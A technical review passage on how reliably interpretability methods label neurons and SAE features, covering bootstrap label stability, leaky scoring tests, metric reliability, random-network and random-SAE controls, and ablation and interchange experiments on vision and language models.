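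Yan and colleagues call their result a guarantee of faithfulness, but it ensures only that the winning label is nearly the best match on the list for inputs like those in the collection. Their motivating example is a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect lung opacity but responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If that hospital treats most of the patients with lung opacity, both labels could score well on any number of X-rays from the same source. If "hospital markings" isn't on the list, the winning label will be wrong even though the guarantee holds. The result also covers only one source of data at a time. This matters because neurons in BERT seemed to follow different patterns in different text collections.

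### Returning several candidate labels

Yan and colleagues also studied stability, meaning whether a unit would get the same label from a different collection. New annotated collections are expensive, so they imitate them with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that resamples the data already at hand:

1. Draw a new collection of the same size from the original one, putting each image back after drawing it. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
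2. Run the labelling method on this collection and record the label it chooses.
3. Repeat this many times (Yan and colleagues used 100 runs).
4. Rank the labels by how often they won, and add them to a set from the top down until the set accounts for at least 95 of the runs.

If "dog" won 70 runs, "puppy" 20, "fur" 6 and "cat" 4, the result would be the set "dog, puppy, fur". This set is more informative than "dog" alone because it shows how much the choice depended on the particular images. The method works with any labelling procedure. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took only about 30% longer than one, because the network has to process each image only once.

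The results differ widely between networks:

| Network | Labelling method | Runs won by the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

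For ConvNeXt-Base, the label that Network Dissection chose most often for a neuron was chosen in barely a quarter of the runs on average. A paper that published a single label for each of those neurons would make the labels seem much more certain than they are.

Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other label's by some margin. If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, the right label can be missing only if it won at most five runs. That is very unlikely if each run has a good chance of finding the right label, and this chance increases with the margin and the size of the collection.

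The margin is often narrow. Mu and Andreas's labels "water" and "water OR river" differed by only 0.01 in IoU. To guarantee a 95% chance of distinguishing labels that close in a single run, the formula above requires more than 200,000 inputs that show the concept or make the unit fire. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent, but they all draw on the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs can be wrong at the same time.

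A poor concept list can also produce a label that is stable but inaccurate. For example, resampling Broden would probably give AlexNet's "horizontal lines" unit the label "crosswalk" repeatedly, making the label appear very stable.

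## Controls for the scoring procedure and the choice of unit

A high score on a sound metric supports a label only if a wrong label, or no label, would have scored lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. For a label's score, the alternatives include that the test items give away the answer, that the score depends on one particular set-up, that an untrained network would score as well, and that the unit is an accident of SAE training.

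### Could a rule score as well without the label?

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, the marks themselves often reveal the answer.

Chen examined the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small, a total of 1,001 runs. Each run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not. The pipeline cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which nearly always falls on the ninth token, the centre. It then marks the strongly activating tokens in these passages and arbitrary tokens in the others. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the text. The language models that had scored the labels averaged 0.838.

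Another rule only counts the marks in each passage. Non-activating passages average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9, and this difference was enough for the rule to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

How well such a rule can do depends only on how the test's authors built the items. If a share $p_+$ of the activating passages has some cue, and a share $p_-$ of the others has it, a rule that answers "yes" to the cue scores

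$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + p_+ - p_-)$$

When Chen built tests with EleutherAI's current code, every non-activating passage had a mark at the same position, while only 4.3% of the activating ones did. If the cue is the absence of that mark, $p_+$ is 0.957 and $p_-$ is 0, so the rule scores 0.978. Drawing the marks for both groups from the same distribution would fix this, because $p_+$ would then equal $p_-$ for every cue in the marks, and no rule that uses only the marks could score above 0.5 on average. Chen derived this fix but did not build a test with it.

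The centre rule's score of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. A wrong inference would change where the marks fall in the non-activating passages. When those marks are placed at random, the centre rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't depend on the marks' positions, so its score of 0.969 is more certain.

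The language models also showed no sign of following the centre cue. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 passages per scorer in which the cue gave the wrong answer. Each of the three scorers still got 14 or 15 of them right, though 16 passages are too few for a firm conclusion. The counting cue is harder to rule out. The language models tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did well, but this could be because features with sharp activations are easier for any scorer.

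Chen's result shows that a balanced accuracy of 0.838 on these items is not enough to establish that the scorer used the label. It does not show that Neuronpedia's labels are wrong. A more direct control is to give each feature another feature's label and score it again. If the score barely falls, the label contributed little to the original score.

Chen tested shuffled labels in simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The test covered 49 features and used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. Both models tested clearly used the labels. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A rule that always predicts activation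 at the same position scored only 0.015, even with the best position chosen afterwards.

Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's short snippets, at 0.478. Those snippets also differ in length and in their share of non-activating text, so the position of the peak may explain only part of the drop. The features ranked fairly similarly on the two sets (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's planned test did not show that the cue reorders them. A scorer trained on such snippets is more exposed to the cue. A small model that Chen trained without labels reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them.

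The passages in OpenAI's simulation tests on GPT-2 XL have a different weakness. The published files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicts constant activation on those five and none elsewhere correlates 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it could not have cheated this way. But the comparison shows how much of a correlation can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. Chen separates the two parts:

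$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-A)(1-P)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{AP}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $A$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and $P$ is the same share for the predicted activations. On 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, and 0.027 of that came from the between-passage term. The within-passage term is the better test of a label like "full stops", because the label describes particular tokens.

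### Would another pipeline give the same score?

Even a scorer that reads the label may give a different score if someone changes the text collection or the sample of examples. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much this matters for SAE features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and rescored the same features, aiming for about 250 in each experiment. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

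$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score however the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that nearly all the variation in scores comes from the procedure. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
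|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the labels | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. Rewording a label makes little difference to simulation and detection, which is reassuring because a paraphrase should mean the same thing. Drawing different examples from the same collection makes a very large difference, although the feature has not changed. Fuzzing is unreliable in every row, even when only the wording changes.

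Across four text collections, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the top-ranked features changed. For simulation and detection, the top-ten lists from two draws of examples shared about as few features as two random top-ten lists from 250 features would, which is 0.4 on average. The ten best-scoring features presented in a paper may therefore rank highest by chance.

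Some of the variation between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for Python code should behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores also overlapped less than chance between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. A low ICC can also arise because the features all have similar true scores. The scores would then be less erratic than the table suggests, but they still wouldn't help anyone pick out the best features.

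van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of using a different SAE design. The procedure accounted for more variance on every metric. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. They tried only three designs, so a very different one might matter more. Still, a small difference between two papers' scores is weak evidence that one paper has the better SAE.

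Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Its interpretability score averages detection results over a random sample of features. Chanin ran it five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. The average was 0.839 and the standard deviation $s$ was 0.004. For two single runs to differ reliably, the gap has to exceed

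$$2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s = 0.016$$

where 2.776 is the usual 95% cut-off for an estimate from five runs. This stability is compatible with the erratic scores of single features, because the score is an average. If each feature's score had an independent error of 0.10, the average over 250 features would have an error of only about 0.006.

A repeatable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested several SAEBench metrics on synthetic data with known features, but the interpretability score can't be tested this way because it needs real text. Two other metrics failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features associated with one class and checks whether a probe for that class degrades more than the other probes. Spurious Correlation Removal removes the features associated with a misleading attribute and checks whether a biased probe improves. When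 each test removed 500 features, scores fell as SAE training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each from different random seeds. Only seven of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and the interpretability score was not among them. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Researchers can therefore have a score precise enough to compare two particular SAEs and still learn little about the designs, unless they train each design more than once. Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable metric Chanin tested was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing checks how well a few features identify a concept.

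### Would an untrained network score as well?

A stable score may still reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. This test keeps the labelling procedure but randomizes the network itself, unlike the rotation experiment on AlexNet, which scrambled the units of a trained network.

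The study compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to random versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else, and a third was the model before training. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores. The smallest models showed a gap, consistent with an earlier result on a one-layer transformer.

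As a check on the method, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "stop" never had the same vector twice. Labels then scored close to chance. The procedure can therefore detect activations that have nothing to do with the text, but a random transformer's activations still depend on the text, because the same token always enters with the same vector and random weights do not erase the differences between tokens.

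A simplified calculation shows why an SAE could find features there. Suppose an input $x$ combines a few active concepts $z$ out of many, each with its own direction in a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same few concepts are active, but along new directions $WD$. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues' small simulations suggest that random networks may even make the activations sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect explains the result in transformers.

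The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, among the examples used for labelling, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in later layers, so their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

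Defenders of SAEs took this as the explanation. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one contributor argued that single-token features are the easiest to label because a scoring model only has to look for one word. Another blamed the evaluation method and would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse in quality. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They say their result shows only that a high average score does not establish that SAEs found what training adds, not that SAEs miss it.

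Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in their 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features fired on single tokens such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find convincing labels for them. They also pointed out that an SAE is trained without information about what later layers do with the activations. If a feature labelled "DNA" makes DNA-like tokens more likely in the output, patterns in the input text cannot fully explain the feature.

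The defenders seem right that the average score is at fault, but this also limits the conclusions that the score can support. "The word 'stop'" may be an accurate label for a feature of a random transformer, because the feature fires on that word. The control therefore mainly identifies labels that would be true without any training, rather than false labels. A fair comparison for "inside a quotation" would be the best score that any feature of the random network gets for the same label. That score might be above chance, since even random attention passes along some information about earlier tokens.

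### Has the SAE found the network's own features?

An SAE might still divide a trained network's activations into the wrong pieces. Nobody knows the right pieces for a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from known pieces. These were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

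An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the true directions. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

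It is hard to say how far this applies to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is easier than a real model because its artificial features occur independently of one another. But the test also has one active feature for every five dimensions, while their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B typically use 160 features in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. If the real model is about that sparse, its features should interfere with each other less than those in the test.

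For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with partly random ones. They tried three restrictions on the encoder, which decides when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions:

- Fix the decoder's directions at random values and train the encoder.
- Train both, but keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
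- Fix the encoder's weights at random values and train the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They labelled 200 features from each SAE and tested the labels by detection, using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Normal SAEs scored 0.90. SAEs with the 0.8 restriction scored 0.87 according to the paper's summary, and 0.88 in its detailed results for BatchTopK. The restricted SAEs also did as well as normal ones on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.

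This result is weaker evidence against SAE labels than it first appears. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained in the SAE that scored 0.87. Fixing the encoder instead lowered the scores much more, leaving only about 30% of the features above 0.7.

The decoder had room to learn as well. A direction $d$ with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

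$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a useful direction will be almost at right angles to $r$ already, so training can choose $u$ to point that way and reach a similarity of about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted directions have practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but 0.6 could be enough for many tests. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves room for only about 0.31. The factual-editing score then fell modestly, from 0.73 to 0.68, so learned directions cannot account for all of it.

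The word "match" also overstates how well the random baselines performed against normal SAEs. Across several layers and models, normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in factual editing. Each interpretability score comes from a single run. The safest conclusion is that a high interpretability score does not require accurate decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict against SAEs.

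### Do two SAEs find the same features?

If an SAE uncovers features that belong to the network, another SAE trained on the same network should find most of them too. In a second run, Bricken and colleagues found close counterparts to their features for DNA (with a correlation of 0.92 between the activations), Hebrew text (0.92) and base64, a way of encoding data as text (0.85). These features may not be typical, since they are striking ones that the researchers had picked out for study.

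According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features, while Lan and colleagues found that the features of different SAEs still span similar spaces. To reconcile the two results, Gerasimov and colleagues proposed that the features that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur.

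A network might use a plane of activations for French and German text. One SAE might describe the plane with a feature for French and a feature for German. Another might use a feature for both languages and a feature for the difference between them. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, and all four labels can be accurate. The two SAEs share the plane but not the features, so a good score in the first SAE is not enough to support the claim that the network has a "French" unit.

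To test the effect of training data size, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and paired their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction, however, was close to that of the full-data SAE well before 50 million tokens. Interpretability scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in some settings they were higher with less.

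The interpretability score also depended on which activations the researchers used. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as different from each other as possible, the score was higher than with random selection in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A high interpretability score therefore can't replace a check that the same features are found again.

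### Controls to publish beside a score

| Control | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The best score on the same items by a rule that ignores the label | The layout of the test gives away the answer |
| The same scorer with labels shuffled between units | The scorer succeeds without using the label |
| Scores for each unit over several draws of examples and a similar text collection | A steady average hides unreliable scores for single units |
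| Several training runs of each SAE design under comparison | The winning design was lucky in its random seed |
| The same procedure on a network with random weights, with the entropy of each feature | The label describes a pattern in the text that needs no training |
| SAEs with a random encoder or decoder | The score doesn't depend on the part that the SAE learned |
| The share of labelled features that recur in another SAE | The unit belongs to one SAE and not to the network |

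## Testing whether the network uses the labelled concept

The scores and controls described so far compare a label with a unit's activation. They can't show what the rest of the network does with that activation. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, made this one of his main objections to the idea that single units represent concepts. He argues that part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions:

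- **Coactivation.** The part activates on instances of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

Network Dissection tests only coactivation, and Freiesleben finds even that evidence weak because the IoU cut-off is 0.04. He cites follow-up work from 2018 on functional role, in which removing units lowered performance on a class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. One network had up to 37 units labelled "airplane". He infers that removing all 37 would probably make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes.

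That inference doesn't follow. If later layers need only one active airplane unit to recognise an airplane, removing any single unit would change nothing, even though removing all 37 would leave the network unable to recognise airplanes. A researcher has to remove them together to find out whether the network uses them. But Freiesleben is right that a label needs evidence about functional role. He says he would be convinced by a network in which units coactivate with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction.

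### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran experiments of this kind on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer by IoU, as in Network Dissection, but used a segmentation model (software that marks the objects in a picture) instead of human annotations. They then measured how much each scene depended on each unit. For "ski resort", the procedure was:

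1. Force one unit's activation to zero and leave the rest of the network as it is, without retraining.
2. Measure how well the network separates ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50%.
3. Repeat this for every unit, and rank the units by how much accuracy they cost on the training images.
4. Remove the top-ranked units together and measure accuracy on separate validation images.

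| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced scores make the change look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, then at a balanced accuracy of $A$ it recognises a share $2A - 1$ of the ski resorts. That share falls from 63% to 28% when four units are removed, and to 7% when 20 are. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

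The four units whose removal most damaged recognition of ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is encouraging, but Bau and colleagues looked at the labels after picking the units, and many outdoor labels would have seemed to suit a ski resort. A stricter test would be to pick the "snow" unit for its label, predict that removing it will reduce accuracy on igloos and glaciers but not beaches, and then check. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scenes tended to match their concepts more closely, which connects labels with use across the layer as a whole but doesn't confirm any particular label.

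Removing the 20 units also reduced accuracy on scenes other than ski resorts. Each of the 365 scenes has the same number of validation images, so misclassifying every ski resort image could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so more than half of the loss must have come from other scenes. This would support the labels if those scenes were snowy or mountainous, but the overall average doesn't show which scenes lost accuracy.

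Bau and colleagues also examined an adversarial attack, in which a change to the image too small for a person to see made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The attack reduced the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these. The "bed" unit fired without a bed and the network classified the image as a bedroom, as one would expect if later layers use the unit as evidence of beds. This is more interesting than the fact that important units changed, since any successful attack has to change activations that the answer depends on.

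### Removing and adding objects in generated images

The same study included a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its units activate before the picture exists, so labelling one "tree" suggests that it helps to draw trees. This time Bau and colleagues chose units by their labels. In one layer of a generator trained on photographs of churches, they set to zero the 20 units with the highest IoU with trees in the output. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden.

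This is better evidence for the labels than the ski-resort result, because the labels predicted which objects would shrink. The success was only partial, since almost half of the tree area remained. The segmentation model that supplied the labels also measured the result, so if it confuses trees with hedges, the units may represent greenery in general.

Bau and colleagues also forced 20 "door" units to a high activation at chosen places in the picture. On a building, this usually added a door in a size and style that suited the building, most easily where there was already a window. It was nearly impossible to add a door to the sky or a tree. So these units promote a door only where the surrounding activations allow one, a condition that is missing from the label "door".

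An earlier study of such generators, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, gives a formula for the size of these effects. Let $x_{\text{on}}$ be the image with a set of units $U$ forced on, $x_{\text{off}}$ the image with them set to zero, and $s_c(x)$ the presence of concept $c$ in an image according to the segmentation model. The average causal effect is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

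with the averages taken over many images and locations. The researchers searched for the units with the largest effect on trees, and removing these eliminated more trees than removing the units with the highest IoU. The units that match trees best are therefore not exactly the ones that do most to produce them.

In generated conference rooms, setting 20 of 512 units to zero erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has not learned to leave out chairs because they define a conference room. A simpler explanation may be that other chair units were still active. One layer of their living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave 45. If the conference-room generator has as many chair units, removing more of them would show whether the chairs eventually disappear.

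In the 2018 study, people looked through the units' top images and marked 20 units that seemed to produce visual flaws. Setting these units to zero reduced the generated images' distance from real photographs, by a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, the study also set 20 random units to zero, which left the distance at 43.17, so the improvement did not come merely from removing 20 units.

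### Three ways to replace an activation

All these experiments set units to zero or to a high fixed value. Two common alternatives are to set a unit to its average activation or to its activation on another input.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The network needs the unit to be active |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a dataset | The network uses the way the unit varies between inputs |
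| Interchange intervention | The unit's activation on a chosen second input | The unit carries the information that differs between the two inputs, if the output changes as the label predicts |

Mean ablation, interchange and zero ablation can give very different results for the same unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on images with a chair and 8 on images without one, and that 10% of images have a chair. On a photograph of a chair, mean ablation replaces the activation with its average of 8.2, a drop of 1.8, which removes most of the signal about chairs. An interchange with a photograph that has no chair lowers it by 2. Zero ablation lowers it by 10, five times the difference that a chair makes. If accuracy then collapses, this may be because later layers rely on a steady input of about 8, which has nothing to do with chairs.

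*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly places zero and mean ablation on one scale of doses, with a window of natural values and a tail of unnatural ones. Zero can be a natural value in the many image networks that apply ReLU, which produces many zeros. One silent channel is therefore normal in these networks, though 492 silent at once is not. Mean ablation can set a unit to an unnatural value. If a unit's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, which never occurs.

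Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject tests that delete concepts, partly for this reason. Deep networks can behave unpredictably on unnatural activations, and nobody can guarantee that setting a value to zero, for example, removes all of one concept and nothing else. They cite a case where researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features by changing only how it behaved on unnatural inputs. These are good reasons not to rely on a deletion test alone, but rejecting all such tests seems too strong. The random-unit control in *GAN Dissection* would have exposed damage that any ablation causes. An interchange intervention uses a value that the unit takes on a real input, although the combination of that value with the other activations may never occur naturally.

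### Backup units

An ablation can also have too small an effect, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. The best-known example in language models uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Certain attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, make the right name more likely. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, earlier work found that when researchers ablate these heads, a backup head takes over and the heads that make the name less likely have a weaker effect.

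*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. It is therefore unclear whether a label like "retrieves the capital" belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that have it after the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in models of several sizes and families, although the repair was incomplete. It measured the compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the model's output with the total change after the head's ablation. For example, if a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers that score by only 0.5, changes elsewhere have made up 1.5, and the drop alone greatly understates the head's direct contribution.

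Some heads in the last layer showed this compensation too, even though no attention or feed-forward layer comes after them. Part of the cause is normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. When one contribution to the activations is removed, the rescaling can enlarge the others.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the idea that the network is repairing itself. It argues that some heads already counteract the main heads in the intact model, and do so less when the main heads are removed. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the relationship it proposes behaved this way. On either account, testing one unit at a time can miss units that matter. One way to find backups is to ablate the main units first and then check which others become more important.

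### Specific and general damage

Ablation results also depend on whether the researcher measures overall accuracy or accuracy on individual classes. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, and suggested that studying highly selective units could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing such units. Removing a unit selective for beds barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on one class. The ski-resort result shows the same pattern.

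Looking at only one class causes the opposite mistake. If removing a "chair" unit lowers accuracy on chairs by 10 points and on every other class by 9, only 1 point of the loss is specific to chairs. A simple correction is to subtract the average drop on the other classes:

$$\text{specific effect} = \text{drop on the labelled class} - \text{average drop on other classes}$$

The effect of ablation also varies a lot between classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters in layers of VGG-19, another image classifier. Accuracy fell much more than average for some classes and rose for others. With hundreds of classes, a researcher could find a large drop for almost any ablation and then think of a label to match it. It is safer to predict which classes will be affected before the ablation, or to check the drop on new images, as Bau and colleagues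 did.

Ji and colleagues ablated a single ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly on cats and their relatives. This is good evidence that the network uses the neuron to recognise felines, but not that it uses the neuron as a sign that eyes are present, because removing a neuron for feline fur would probably lower accuracy on the same classes.

### The test with "The year after Y is"

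An interchange intervention can test a more precise prediction, because the label should tell the researcher what the new output will be. Huang and colleagues explain the method with the sentence "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 XL has the label "years". The test goes like this:

1. Run the model on a base sentence, "The year after 2023 is". It should answer 2024.
2. Run it on a source sentence, "The year after 2000 is". It should answer 2001. Record the neuron's activation at the year.
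3. Run the base sentence again, but replace the neuron's activation at the year with the recorded one.
4. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should now be 2001. If it is still 2024, the swap has failed.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of sentence pairs for which the swap produces the source sentence's answer. If $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source sentences of pair $i$, and $a(s_i)$ is the activation recorded on the source, then

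$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{output}(b_i \text{ with } a \leftarrow a(s_i)) = \text{output}(s_i)\big]$$

If 64 of 256 pairs give the source's answer, the IIA is 0.25. How good that is depends on the task. On a task with two equally common answers, such as "he" and "she", about half of random pairs share an answer, so a swap that did nothing would score about 0.5. Researchers therefore have to compare the score with the one they get from swapping randomly chosen neurons.

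Huang and colleagues applied this test to groups of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had given similar labels. They picked common concepts such as numbers, verbs, locations and names, which covered about 80,000 of the labels, and designed two tasks for each concept. In one number task, the model had to convert miles to kilometres, as in "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (3.2". In a location task, it had to name a country's capital. Each task used 256 pairs built from at least 30 words or phrases, and included only inputs that the model already completed correctly. They swapped activations at the word in question for neurons in the first 24 layers, and at the last token for neurons in later layers.

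They ranked the neurons in three ways, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

- by the score of GPT-4's label for the concept;
- by how well activation correlated with the concept's words in the test sentences;
- at random.

Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and better only on numbers. Neurons chosen by correlation did far better than both on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when Huang and colleagues combined several consecutive layers. They found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted.

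### What the failed swaps imply

Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verbs or places could do about as well by picking neurons at random as by using GPT-4's labels to choose them. The comparison with the correlation ranking favors correlation, because that ranking used the test sentences themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from ordinary text. But this advantage can't explain why the labels did no better than chance.

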